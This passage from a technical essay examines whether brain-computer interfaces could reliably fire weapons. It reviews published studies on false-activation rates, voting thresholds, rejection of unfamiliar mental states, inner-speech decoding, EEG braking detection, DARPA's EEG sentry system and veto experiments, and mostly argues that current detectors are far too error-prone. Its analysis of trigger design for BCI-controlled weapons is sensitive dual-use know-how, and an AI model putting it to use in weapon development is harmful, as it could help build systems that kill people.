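The man spelled with the clicks. Software highlighted the rows of an on-screen keyboard in turn, then the keys within the row he selected. Before that, he tried a board of pictures in a single session, with a stricter rule of ten votes out of ten. The table gives the result of that session and the medians across the spelling sessions.

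| Votes needed | Sensitivity | False activations per minute | Start of grasp to detection | Start of grasp to click on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 (picture board) | 93% | None recorded | Not reported | 1.23 s |
| 7 of 7 (spelling) | 94.9% | 0.029 (1.7 an hour) | 0.75 s | 0.93 s |
| 4 of 7 (spelling) | 97.8% | 0.101 (6 an hour) | 0.48 s | 0.68 s |

These figures are impressive for a detector used for three months without retraining. The difference in false activations between four and seven votes could be due to chance (P = 0.2), but the gain in speed was statistically significant.

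The medians may also understate the false-activation rates. At seven votes, the 95% confidence interval for the mean was 0.04 to 0.24 a minute, entirely above the median of 0.029. This happens when most sessions have few errors and some have many. The mean is more important for a weapon because it determines how many unintended shots to expect over a long deployment. A rate of 0.24 a minute would be about 14 an hour.

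### A speller's threshold on a weapon

The spelling sessions began with a threshold of seven votes. After several sessions, the man said he would prefer more sensitivity, even if it meant more false activations, and the researchers lowered the threshold to four. His median spelling speed rose from 9.1 to 10.2 correct characters a minute. This was a sensible choice for a speller, where the user can delete a mistake in a few seconds, but for a weapon, avoiding false activations matters more than sensitivity.

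A weapon would also receive commands much less often. With four votes, the man made about 11.6 correct clicks a minute and 0.1 false ones, so over 99% of clicks were genuine. If the detector performed equally well for a gunner who gave one command to fire every ten minutes, it would detect about 0.098 genuine commands a minute and produce 0.101 false ones, so about half of all shots would be unintended. With seven votes, nearly a quarter of shots would be unintended.

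Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of deciding whether a signal is present in noise, shows how strict the detector should be. If x is the recorded activity, the detector should act only when

To minimize expected loss, a brain-computer interface should register a command only when P(x | command) / P(x | no command) > [P(no command) / P(command)] × [loss from a false activation / loss from a missed command], where x is the measured brain signal and correct decisions carry no loss. The interface therefore needs stronger evidence when commands are rarer or when a false activation is more harmful relative to a missed command.

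The left side measures how strongly the activity points to a command. The first term on the right measures how rare commands are. This term was about 5.5 for the man at the keyboard, if each grasp lasted 0.8 seconds, and would be 599 for a gunner who gives a one-second command every ten minutes. The gunner's detector would therefore need evidence about a hundred times stronger, even if mistakes were equally serious in both cases. The second term increases the evidence needed further, by an amount that depends on the acceptable failure rate.

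Candrea and colleagues trained their network as if rest and grasp were equally common, and it picked whichever was more probable. The voting step therefore had to account for how rare commands were and how serious mistakes would be.

### Why extra votes help less than expected

If errors were independent, voting would be extremely effective. With a probability p that any one classification is wrong, the chance of at least k wrong votes among n is

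P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of n. Suppose 5% of the classifications made during rest are wrong. At ten decisions a second, a four-vote threshold would then give about 0.12 false activations a minute, close to the 0.101 that Candrea and colleagues measured. By the same formula, a seven-vote threshold should produce a false activation about once in four years of continuous use. Their median rate at seven votes was one every 34 minutes.

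The formula fails because errors come in runs. Each decision the network makes uses ten sets of numbers, nine of which it also used for the previous decision. The brain activity that causes an error can also last for several decisions. If an operator shifts his hand to get comfortable, the motor cortex may be active for most of a second, and all seven votes can be wrong for the same reason. Voting removes isolated errors, such as those caused by a brief burst of noise. It gives less protection when a startled operator clenches his hand and keeps it clenched, since that activity could outlast the voting window.

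Kueper and colleagues found that requiring two consecutive positive windows instead of one improved all three of their single classifiers. Requiring a third did not significantly improve any of them further and made one worse. Each window was one second long and started only 50 milliseconds after the last, so the third added little new information. Waiting for it also left less time for a valid detection, because any detection more than 0.15 seconds after the movement began counted as a miss.

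Combining different types of classifier was more successful, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The best pairs got a median of 65% of trials right, with significantly fewer early detections than the best single classifier.

Treating related measurements as independent has caused errors in medicine too. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) tested ten published EEG analyses meant to reveal whether unresponsive patients can follow instructions. They used recordings of patients who had received no instructions. Three of the ten analyses wrongly classified between 14% and 23% of patients as responding.

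One of those three treated several overlapping estimates from the same command period as independent. Accounting for the overlap on a subset of the recordings made the typical variance 3.9 times larger and cut false positives from 23.1% to 0.6%.

Repeating a test caused the opposite problem. Another of the analyses wrongly classified 14.1% of patients as responding after one run, but after seven runs 62.9% had at least one positive result, close to the roughly 65% expected if the runs were fully independent. A BCI weapon could have both problems, because neighbouring votes tend to be wrong together and false activations accumulate over hours of use. Developers could measure the combined effect in the same way, by running the complete detector, including votes and lock-out, on long recordings of operators giving no commands.

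Any change to the detector would require repeating the test. In simulations by Candrea and colleagues, retraining the detector on earlier spelling sessions raised sensitivity from 97.3% to 99.1%, but it also raised false activations from 0.157 to 0.641 a minute. When the participant's brain signals later weakened and the original detector began to miss clicks, the researchers trained a replacement, which worked best with six votes.

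### Trading speed for accuracy

A detector can usually improve its accuracy by waiting for more data. If the noise in successive measurements were independent, averaging n of them would reduce it by a factor of √n, so halving the noise would take four times as long. The gain is smaller when the measurements overlap.

In an early trial of stent electrodes, slower detection was much more accurate. The trial, described in *Assessment of Safety of a Fully Implanted Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface* (2023), followed four men with severe paralysis for a year after doctors threaded the electrodes through the jugular vein to the motor cortex. For choosing one of five targets by brain signals alone, Candrea and colleagues quote an accuracy of 97.4% when detection took 2.5 seconds, but only about 82% when it took 0.9 seconds. The faster setting made about seven times as many errors. An armed vehicle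 travelling at 36 kilometres an hour would cover 25 metres in 2.5 seconds, compared with 9 metres in 0.9 seconds.

Adding commands also makes the task harder. *Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Implant Shows Feasibility, Safety in Treating Upper-Limb Paralysis* (Meglio, 2023) reports that accuracy in the same trial averaged 85.2% for two classes, such as rest and ankle movement, but 41.1% for five or more.

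Some detectors gather evidence continuously instead of counting votes. Tortora and colleagues had ten people play a shooting game in which they fired by slightly closing both hands. Muscle sensors controlled the gun, and the researchers tested afterwards whether EEG could show when the players were moving. Their running score D updated eight times a second according to

Dₜ = αDₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)pₜ,

where pₜ is the latest probability of movement and α is usually 0.9. For most players the detector switched on above 0.65 and off below 0.35, and in between it kept its previous state. The gap between the two thresholds stops the output from flickering. But a score that starts at zero needs ten updates, or 1.25 seconds, to reach 0.65, even if the classifier is completely certain from the first one. The system was right in 80% of its decisions, which still leaves 96 wrong decisions a minute, although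 many of these would belong to the same false activation.

Designers often choose settings like these by maximising a single score that combines speed and accuracy. Jiménez and Rodríguez (2026), in *A Methodological Framework for Explicit Control of the Speed–Accuracy Trade-off*, propose measuring the two separately. Their framework suits P300 systems, which repeat a set of flashes until the evidence is strong enough. If t is the full number of repetitions and t* the number actually used, the gain in speed is

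Gain = (t − t*) / t.

If A is the accuracy with all repetitions and A* the accuracy after stopping early, the share of accuracy kept is

Conservation = A* / A.

The designer then chooses α, here a weight between 0 and 1, and maximises

α × Gain + (1 − α) × Conservation.

Suppose a system reaches 95% accuracy after 20 repetitions, 94% after 10 and 80% after 4. With α = 0.75, stopping after 4 repetitions scores 0.81 and stopping after 10 scores 0.62, so the faster setting is better. With α = 0.25, the scores are 0.83 and 0.87, which favors the more accurate setting.

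Jiménez and Rodríguez tested this on recordings from 63 people and found that the information transfer rate, the field's most widely used combined score, favours speed. Systems tuned to maximise it behaved most like those with α between 0.6 and 0.8. In one dataset, about 60% of the results tuned this way reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 90% at α = 0.25. They recommend α values below 0.5 for safety-critical uses such as wheelchairs and robots.

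Making the choice explicit is an improvement, but a weighted sum is a poor rule for a trigger. Even at α = 0.25, a large enough gain in speed can make up for losing almost a third of the system's accuracy. It would be safer to set a maximum rate of false activations first and then choose the fastest and most sensitive detector that stays below it. Jiménez and Rodríguez come closer to this when they show how to choose settings that meet a minimum accuracy. However, their tests used cued recordings that always contained a target, so they did not measure how often a system would act when the user intended no command.

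### Scalp recordings in continuous use

Crell and colleagues set a maximum false-activation rate, and their results show that EEG is far from what a weapon would need. After the cued training, nine people clenched a fist whenever they liked, on average about every four seconds. The detector found 22.3% of the movements when limited to 0.5 false activations a minute, 31.8% when limited to one, and 39.1% when limited to two. At the limit of one a minute, a gunner might have to try three times to fire one deliberate shot, and the weapon could fire by accident up to 60 times an hour.

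Even these figures overstate performance, because the researchers chose each person's threshold using the same recording on which they measured performance, and that recording lasted only about five and a half minutes. They counted a detection as correct if it came between half a second before a movement and one second after it. Movements came every four seconds, so these periods covered nearly 40% of the recording, and some random detections would have counted as correct. Performance also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points at the middle setting.

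Crell and colleagues cite earlier EEG studies that did better. One, with nine people, detected over 80% of movements with fewer than two false activations a minute. Another, with four people, detected 56.2% with 0.7 a minute. Crell and colleagues were mainly testing a faster way to collect training data and used a simple decoder, so a better decoder might close some of the gap. But even 0.7 false activations a minute is 42 an hour, and Candrea and colleagues' implant had about a seventh of that rate while detecting nearly every command.

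Another option is to suspend detection until the user's brain activity is steady. *Freeze the BCI until the user is ready* (George, Bonnet and Lécuyer, 2011) reports a pilot study with four people that did this before each cued movement. For imagined movements, false positives fell from an average of 13.75 to 9.25 in 30 trials, although one person's rose from 2 to 6. The system started detection after ten seconds even if activity had not steadied. A weapon would have to keep detection suspended, which could leave an operator under shellfire unable to give any command.

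Reported error rates are much lower for systems that combine EEG with another signal, though they are not always given in a useful unit. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a robotic arm controlled by flickering targets and eye signals, with a false positive rate of 1.25% in a spelling task. If that means 1.25% of decisions were wrong when the user intended no command, a system making one decision a second would produce 45 false activations an hour. The review recommends measuring how such errors accumulate over hours or days of use.

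## Rejecting thoughts and mental states that are not commands

Engineers usually train detectors to recognize rest using recordings of people sitting still in a laboratory. An operator in the field may be frightened, in pain or going over a plan of attack. Engineers have two main ways to stop a decoder from treating these states as commands. They can make it reject any activity unlike its training data, or train it to reject the unwanted states using examples of them.

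### Why an unfamiliar state becomes a command

Many decoders end with a function called softmax, which turns the score for each class into a probability:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zₖ is the score for class k. If the classes are "fire", "turn" and "rest", the three probabilities always add up to one. As *An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* (2026) points out, this holds even for inputs that belong to none of the classes. The decoder has no way to answer "none of these", so a gunner's fear has to come out as fire, turn or rest.

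A decoder can also assign a high probability to input unlike anything in its calibration data. Suppose the scores are 2 for "fire" and 0 for the other two options, which gives "fire" a probability of 79%. If the decoder simply adds up weighted features, with no offset, doubling every feature doubles every score and raises the probability to 96%. Muscle tension that enlarged all the features by the same factor would therefore raise the probability of "fire", even if calibration had included no such tension.

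Devices controlled by muscle signals have the same weakness. *Big data in myoelectric control* (2024) found that classifier confidence stayed extremely high when people made gestures not used in training, and warned that this could send an erroneous command to a remotely operated robot.

### Refusing unfamiliar activity

Researchers call data that differ substantially from the training data out-of-distribution. A decoder that can detect such data can refuse to act on them. *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a system that does this in two stages. Every 0.125 seconds, a small neural network examines the latest two seconds of EEG and classifies them as rest or task. Rest produces no action. If the network detects a task, a second network decides between imagined left-hand and right-hand movement, and the system calculates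 how unfamiliar the activity is:

S = E + D + T.

E is high when the second network's scores fit the trained commands poorly. D measures how far the network's internal features lie from those of the training examples. T measures how abruptly the network's internal features have changed over the last three windows. The system puts the three on a common scale, adds them to get S, and issues a command only if S is below a threshold.

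The researchers tested the system on two public datasets, one with recordings of nine people and the other with four. They trained the second stage only on imagined hand movements, then presented imagined foot movements as the unfamiliar activity, along with imagined tongue movements in the larger dataset. The first stage classified 80.6% of windows correctly in the larger dataset and 79.7% in the smaller. These figures exclude the half-second after each imagined movement ended, when rest and task are hardest to tell apart.

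The researchers evaluated the second stage by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar window gets a higher S than a randomly chosen window of a trained command. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.70 in the larger dataset and 0.86 in the smaller. Results for the nine people ranged from 0.51 to 0.92.

The study doesn't report what share of unfamiliar windows would get through at a particular threshold, and AUROC doesn't give that share. A rough estimate, assuming the scores for familiar and unfamiliar activity follow bell curves of equal width, suggests that neither a lenient nor a strict threshold would be much use on a weapon. A threshold that blocked only 5% of genuine commands would let through about 82% of unfamiliar windows at an AUROC of 0.70, and 55% at 0.86. A threshold that let through only 1% of unfamiliar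 windows would block about 94% of genuine commands at 0.70, and 79% at 0.86.

The researchers also tested only a narrow range of unfamiliar activity, leaving emotions, artefacts and unexpected external stimuli to future work. They replayed recordings instead of having people control a device. Their method might flag the startle from a shell burst more reliably than an imagined foot movement, because a startle changes the EEG abruptly and should raise T. A gunner calmly picturing a shot would produce steadier activity, which the method would be less likely to flag.

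In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) tested seven rejection methods on three datasets. They left one class (a movement or rest) out of training, checked whether the decoder was less certain about it, and repeated this for each class. The median AUROCs of the best method on each dataset were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.69. The 0.60 came from the nine-person dataset that the two-stage system also used, though the two studies trained on different sets of commands.

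EEG varies so much that a decoder can be less certain about a command it was trained on than about a movement that was not in its training data. Mulder and colleagues found that rejection generally worked better for people whose commands the decoder classified well. This is encouraging, because an operator with poor control would not be given a weapon. But rejection was worse than chance for some users with excellent control (an AUROC of 0.95 for their trained commands), so developers would have to test it separately for each operator.

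Researchers also disagree about which methods work. In the two-stage system, E alone was barely above chance, with an average AUROC of 0.52, while D alone reached 0.75. Mulder and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with two methods that modelled the network's internal features performing worst. Their most reliable method ran the same network 50 times with random parts switched off and measured the uncertainty of the averaged answer.

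In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) altered hospital EEG recordings, for example by swapping electrodes or changing filters. Methods based on the classifier largely failed to detect the changes, while a separate model of normal EEG did considerably better. Such a model might detect a badly connected headset, but the study did not test whether it could detect an unfamiliar thought.

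### Imagined and attempted movement

A decoder can learn to ignore imagined actions only if their signals differ from those of commands. Brain imaging shows that the activity behind imagined and real movement partly overlaps. *Shared neural representation between motor execution and kinesthetic imagery* (2026) trained decoders on real finger taps and tested them on imagined ones, and vice versa. Averaged over both directions, the decoders identified the correct finger out of four 32.7% of the time, and 37.5% in a replication, compared with 25% for guessing. *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory* (2026) pooled many imaging studies and found that brain activity during imagined movement overlaps more with activity during holding information in mind than with activity during real movement.

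The overlap looks larger in recordings from electrodes over the motor cortex. *Decoupling simultaneous motor imagination and execution via orthogonal ECoG neural representations* (Pollina, Struber and colleagues, 2026) studied a man with a partial spinal injury who could still reach and bend his wrist back. The main patterns of activity during real movement also accounted for about three quarters of the variation during imagined movement. The researchers then isolated patterns specific to each condition, which let them tell the two real movements apart 90% of the time and the two imagined ones 82% of the time. They could also decode real and imagined movements when he performed both at once.

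This might help a decoder ignore a hand clench caused by startle while the operator steers by imagined movement. However, the study involved one person with implanted electrodes, and all his movements were voluntary.

Watching someone else act may be less likely than imagining an action to be mistaken for a command, at least with implants. *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, by Bougou, Gamez and colleagues, reports recordings from two people with paralysis. Their motor cortex strongly encoded the hand actions they intended, with only weak overlap when they watched hand actions.

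### Training a decoder to treat inner speech as silence

Speech BCIs, which turn attempts to speak into text or a synthetic voice, provide the best test of training on an unwanted state. They should not broadcast what their users are merely thinking. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) argued in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* that private thoughts were unlikely to show up in the brain areas that control movement. But Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* that some private thoughts do appear in those areas.

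Kunz and colleagues used electrodes in the motor cortex to record from four people who had lost intelligible speech, three through amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and one through a stroke. When they imagined saying one of seven short words, the activity resembled a weaker version of the pattern for trying to say it. In one woman, the differences between words were about half as large in inner speech as in attempted speech. Hearing or silently reading a word also produced a similar pattern. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance in all three people tested.

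Inner speech also appeared when nobody had asked for it. One participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, the researchers could partly decode the sequence from a speech area of her brain. They could not when she memorised a single arrow or a drawn line, which suggests that she was silently repeating the three directions. Two others silently counted shapes on a screen, and the numbers decoded from their brain activity tended to rise as they counted. When participants thought freely, the decoder produced mostly gibberish.

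Kunz and colleagues still found a consistent difference between attempted and inner speech when they compared the average activity for all seven attempted words with the average for all seven imagined ones. They called this difference the motor-intent dimension, and it was at least about as large as the differences between words. When they removed it from the data, their decoder confused attempted and imagined words much more often, though it still identified the words about as well.

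Kunz and colleagues then trained a decoder on both attempted and imagined speech. They labelled attempted sentences with their speech sounds and imagined sentences as silence. On held-out sentences, the decoder handled attempted speech about as well as one trained on attempted speech alone, and it produced far less output during imagined speech. They tested it only offline, on recordings, so they have not shown that it works while someone is using the device. Participants were also told to imagine the sentences, and spontaneous thoughts may produce different brain signals.

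### A keyword to unlock decoding

Labelling inner speech as silence doesn't work for people who want to communicate by inner speech, which some participants preferred because it was less tiring. For them, Kunz and colleagues tested a system that produced no output unless the user first imagined saying a keyword, "chittychittybangbang", chosen because it is complex and unlikely to come up otherwise.

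One participant tested this in real time by imagining 40 sentences, each once with the keyword and once without. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials. The keyword controlled when decoding started, but the decoded message was still unreliable. After unlocking, the system got about 43% of words wrong, even though the vocabulary had only 50 words.

The test was also too small to show that accidental unlocking is rare enough to be safe. Even if none of the 40 trials without the keyword had unlocked the system, the true rate could be about 7% per sentence. The participant was imagining set sentences in those trials, so the result doesn't show how often the system would unlock during hours of ordinary thought. A soldier might also rehearse the keyword, or think of it while trying not to. Sankaran and colleagues suggest switching decoding on and off with a clearly different signal,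 such as an attempted hand movement or a glance. This is closer to the confirmation steps proposed for other BCIs.

### Startle and rehearsal in combat

Kunz and colleagues could collect plenty of inner speech because participants produced it on request, but nobody can produce a genuine startle that way. People get used to loud bangs, so one volunteer could not easily supply hundreds of startles, whereas the user of the implanted click detector supplied hundreds of grasps. Researchers also can't ethically make volunteers believe they are about to be killed. Recordings from live-fire training would help, though they would probably still lack much of the fear and pain of combat.

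Fear may also change the signals of genuine commands, so a decoder that rejects unfamiliar activity might ignore a frightened operator who means to fire. Little evidence shows how large this effect would be. *Effects of user mental state on EEG-BCI performance* (Myrden and Chau, 2015) tested 12 people who steered through a simple maze with an EEG system. Performance was 7% above average when they reported moderate frustration and 7% below average when they reported little fatigue, so mild strain does not always make control worse. However, frustration with a maze is a poor guide to fear in combat.

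Mental rehearsal is harder to reject than startle, even with unlimited training data. The motor-intent dimension separates trying to move from only imagining it. A paralysed person can try to clench a fist without the hand moving, but an able-bodied gunner who tries will usually clench it, and could just as well press a button. Hands-free control for able-bodied soldiers therefore generally relies on imagined movement. If imagining clenched fists fires the gun, a gunner who imagines clenching them while mentally practising a shot may produce the same signal.

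If mental rehearsal and a real command produce the same signals, no training can separate them. Labelling rehearsal as "rest" would teach the decoder to ignore real commands as well. If a gunner mentally rehearsed the movement nine times for every time they meant to fire, nine out of ten detected commands would be unintended.

Designers could reduce this risk by choosing a command unrelated to shooting, such as imagining a tongue movement. At first, a gunner picturing an attack would have little reason to imagine that movement. But after months of using it to fire, they might start to imagine it whenever they mentally practised a shot.

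## Acting on brain signals before the operator can cancel

A decoder can identify an intention correctly and still act on it too early, because people often prepare an action and then drop it. *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Mirabella, 2012) gives the example of a pedestrian who is about to cross a road but stops when a car suddenly appears. With a pedal or a trigger, the operator has some time to change their mind while the limb moves. Some BCIs are designed to save that time by acting on the brain's early reaction to an event. Researchers have tested this mainly for braking by drivers and for finding targets in images.

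### Braking before the foot moves

When the car ahead brakes hard, a driver needs roughly two thirds of a second to see the brake lights, decide, and move the right foot from the accelerator to the brake. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016), a review of the Berlin group's own work, describes an experiment in which Stefan Haufe and colleagues tried to detect the intention to brake before the pedal moved. Eighteen people drove a simulator at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind a computer-controlled car that braked suddenly every 20 to 40 seconds. The researchers recorded EEG from 64 electrodes, muscle activity from the right leg, and the positions of both pedals.

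Each emergency produced an overlapping sequence of brain responses. The visual cortex responded to the brake lights, a P300 followed as the driver registered their importance, and a readiness potential appeared as the driver prepared to move the leg. Haufe told MIT Technology Review that none of these signals was specific to braking, and that only the combination indicated a sudden emergency.

A classifier that combined brain, muscle and pedal signals recognised emergencies earlier than one that used the pedals alone. The group estimated that it was about 130 milliseconds faster, which shortens the stopping distance at 100 km/h by 3.66 metres. Haufe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 20 people in a real car on a closed test track. They found the same sequence of responses, and the brain and muscle signals again improved early detection.

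An ordinary distraction can delay a driver's braking by about as much time as this system saves. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving*, tested 30 people in a simulator. They braked in emergencies 67 milliseconds later when listening for repeats in a string of digits, 107 milliseconds later when matching arrows on a display, and 126 milliseconds later when mentally rotating the arrows.

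At its best setting, the detector would also have braked hard by mistake almost twice an hour, according to Science News. In the simulator, where the car ahead braked about 120 times an hour, false alarms were a small share of all braking. A driver on a real road might need to brake that hard only once in 100 hours, and the same detector would then produce nearly 200 false emergency stops for every real one. The cognitive neuroscientist Raja Parasuraman told Science News that the false alarm rate would have to fall before the system could be useful.

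### Later braking studies

Later studies often report high accuracy without giving the number of false stops per hour. *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) provides enough detail to estimate that rate. In tests with ten drivers, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.94 for recognising an emergency stop 200 milliseconds before the driver touched the brake. However, it detected only 63% of emergencies, and 62% of its alarms were genuine.

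Each driver's test data contained an average of 104 emergency stops and 3,325 windows of normal driving, so about 1.2% of the normal windows must have set off the detector. At two decisions a second, that rate would produce around 87 false alarms an hour, although neighbouring errors would often belong to the same event. Liang and colleagues say this performance clearly falls short of what a practical system needs.

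They also asked the drivers to brake normally from time to time, whenever they chose. The detector could hardly distinguish normal braking from not braking, with an F1 score of at most 0.20 even at the moment the pedal moved. The average EEG varied by up to 6.5 millionths of a volt in emergencies but only 1.8 in normal braking, which produced no wave resembling a P300.

Much of the detector's success therefore seems to come from the brain's reaction to the brake lights. That is acceptable for an emergency brake, because a car suddenly slowing ahead is usually a good reason to brake. It is worrying for a weapon, because the detector could barely find braking that drivers chose to do without an outside cue.

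Very early detection raises the same problem. Nguyen and Chung (2019), in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, detected emergency braking in ten people about 600 milliseconds before they braked, with 91% accuracy. If their drivers reacted about as fast as those in Liang and colleagues' study, who took 763 milliseconds on average, the detection came about 160 milliseconds after the emergency began, when a driver would hardly have had time to decide anything.

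A detector may also learn to recognise one kind of emergency and miss another. *Detection of multi class emergency situations* compared three kinds in a simulator and found a different sequence of brain responses for each. Drivers' condition matters too. Hernández, Martinez Mozos and colleagues (2018), in *EEG-Based Detection of Braking Intention Under Different Car Driving Conditions*, tested drivers under stress, extra workload and fatigue. According to Liang and colleagues' summary, accuracy averaged more than 70%. That leaves a lot of room for error, even though the conditions were much milder than combat.

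Muscle signals help to recognize a driver's intention to brake. Ju, Feleke and colleagues (2024) combined them with EEG in *Synchronous hybrid brain–computer interfaces for recognizing emergency braking intention*, reaching about 95% accuracy while gaining less than 300 milliseconds. Leg activity is better evidence than a reaction to brake lights that a driver has committed to braking, but it comes later.

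In the most recent work, *EEG-Based Emergency Braking Intensity Prediction Using Blind Source Separation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted how hard a driver would be braking 200 milliseconds later, not just whether the driver would brake. They used recordings from Haufe's 18 drivers and 14 new ones. Their errors were 8% smaller than those of earlier methods on Haufe's recordings and 24% smaller on the new ones. But they analysed only the three seconds around each stop, so their results don't show what the system would do during hours of uneventful driving.

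In *Mind2Drive* (Alosaimi, Alhamdan and colleagues, 2026), four people each drove a small electric car eight times around the same nine-kilometre route on public roads in Durham. The best of 12 neural networks predicted whether the car would go straight, left or right with 90.7% accuracy, and performance barely fell when it predicted a second ahead.

This result probably overstates how well EEG reveals an intention to turn. Alosaimi and colleagues labelled each stretch of EEG by what the car was doing up to a second later. A turn can last several seconds, so much of the EEG labelled as preceding a turn may have been recorded during the turn itself. The networks also did better on nearly raw EEG than on EEG that software had cleaned of artefacts, possibly because signals from glances and arm movements helped them identify turns.

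### Flagging targets for a second look

Reactive BCIs for target recognition use rapid serial visual presentation, flashing aerial images at an analyst, usually two to ten a second, to speed up the search of large photographs. At ten images a second, another three to five images appear before the P300 arrives, so the software has to use the P300's timing to work out which image evoked it. The images most likely to contain targets then go back to the analyst for closer examination, as *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance* explains.

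A single P300 is hard to detect reliably. In *Multirapid Serial Visual Presentation Framework for EEG-Based Target Detection*, Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2017) therefore showed three images at once and made each target appear three times, so that the software could combine several responses.

Speed may also make people less careful. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* reports a test, without EEG, of 44 people. When they saw an image as a rapid series of segments rather than all at once, they found more of the targets (65% compared with 50%), but they also reported a target that wasn't there more often (17% of the time compared with 10%). They may simply have needed less evidence before answering yes.

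DARPA built a field system on this principle, the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, to help soldiers spot distant people and vehicles. A 120-megapixel camera on a tripod covered a 120-degree field of view. Software picked out possible threats and could also highlight seemingly irrelevant events that can indicate a threat, such as a bird flying past or a swaying branch. An operator in an EEG cap viewed the selected images at about ten a second, and the EEG showed which ones the operator's brain had responded to as significant.

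*Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (DARPA, 2012) reported that a camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. Adding an operator wearing an EEG cap cut false alarms to five an hour, and the system recognised 91% of targets. Adding a commercial radar raised detection to 100%.

MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) reports the same improvement in percentages, with false alarms falling from 35% to 0.2%. These percentages match the hourly figures divided by 2,304, DARPA's count of "target events" per hour. DARPA doesn't explain whether these were real targets or everything that might have been one. Either way, an event occurred every 1.6 seconds on average, which is far busier than ordinary sentry duty.

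The computer scientist Devi Parikh warned in the same article that the P300 may also differ enough between people to require individual calibration. *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* reuses recordings from the programme. One clip in ten showed a person or vehicle, and participants pressed a button whenever they saw one. Their EEG may therefore reflect some preparation for the button press as well as recognition of the target.

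In DARPA's system, the brain signal only highlights images for further review, according to Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering*. Five false alarms an hour therefore mean that someone checks five images unnecessarily. If the same signal fired a gun, the gun would shoot five times an hour at things that were not targets.

Correct detections would also be a problem. According to DARPA's statement, the brain detects unusual things that the person may not be consciously aware of. This is useful for a sentry, but a gun connected to that signal could shoot someone before the operator knew anyone was there.

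### Libet and the veto

In the 1980s the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to move their right wrist whenever they felt like it. They watched a large clock and afterwards reported when they had decided to move. According to Lavazza's summary of the results, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before unplanned movements, and the reported decision came about 200 milliseconds before them.

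Libet thought that a person could still veto the movement during the first 150 of those milliseconds, but not during the last 50, when it was already under way. Critics have pointed out that brain activity also precedes the decision to cancel. Rusconi and Valleriani reject Libet's view of the veto as an act of a conscious mind separate from brain activity, and believe that specific brain networks carry it out. Under either view, a gunner can cancel a shot if there is enough time.

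People's reports of when they decided to act may be unreliable. Lavazza describes an experiment by Banks and Isham in which a sound followed each button press by 5 to 60 milliseconds. The longer the delay, the later people said they had intended to press, although they hadn't noticed the delay.

In another experiment, Kühn and Brass asked people to respond quickly to a letter on a screen. Sometimes a further signal meant they had to stop, or could choose whether to stop. Participants sometimes said they had chosen to carry on when their reaction times showed they had failed to stop in time. A gunner might likewise sincerely remember deciding to fire when they had only failed to stop themselves in time.

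### A duel with a decoder

Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in the Berlin group tested how late a person can cancel a movement. Blankertz and colleagues describe the 2016 experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten people sat facing a screen, with a button on the floor. They won a point if they pressed the button with a foot while a light on the screen was green, and lost a point if they pressed it after the light turned red. Electrodes on the calf showed when the movement began.

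In stage one, the light turned red at random moments. The researchers used the EEG from this stage to train a decoder to predict presses. In stages two and three, the decoder analysed the EEG continuously and turned the light red when it predicted that the person was about to move.

Participants won about two thirds of trials in stage one but only about one third once the decoder controlled the light. In the later stages, they pressed the button despite a red light in about 20% of trials, and in about 15% they began to move but stopped before pressing it. In the remaining third or so, the light turned red and they showed no sign of moving.

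A red light with no movement could mean that the person cancelled early or that the decoder gave a false alarm. To find out, the researchers looked for a drop in the motor rhythms, a separate sign of preparation. They found one at the moment of prediction in the later stages, but not when the light turned red at random in stage one. At least some of these trials were therefore real cancellations, but the analysis doesn't show how many.

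People almost never moved if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before their calf muscle became active. When it came later, they could not avoid starting the movement, though they could sometimes break it off. The readiness potential had begun more than a second before the movement, so people could still cancel after it started.

The decoder often reacted while participants could still cancel. In trials where the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green, many predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement.

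In roughly 70% of the trials in which the decoder turned the light red, the participant either never moved or broke off the movement. A decoder can therefore act before a person is committed, and if this one had fired a gun instead of changing a light, the gun would have gone off in those trials. The experiment doesn't show how often people change their minds unprompted, because many of the participants would have gone on to press if the light had stayed green.

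### Where the point of no return lies

Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett had already estimated the point of no return in 2008 by a different method. *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2019) explains and tests this method. Participants move a hand whenever they like while beeps sound at random moments. If they already intend to move when a beep sounds, they must cancel the movement; otherwise they can ignore the beep.

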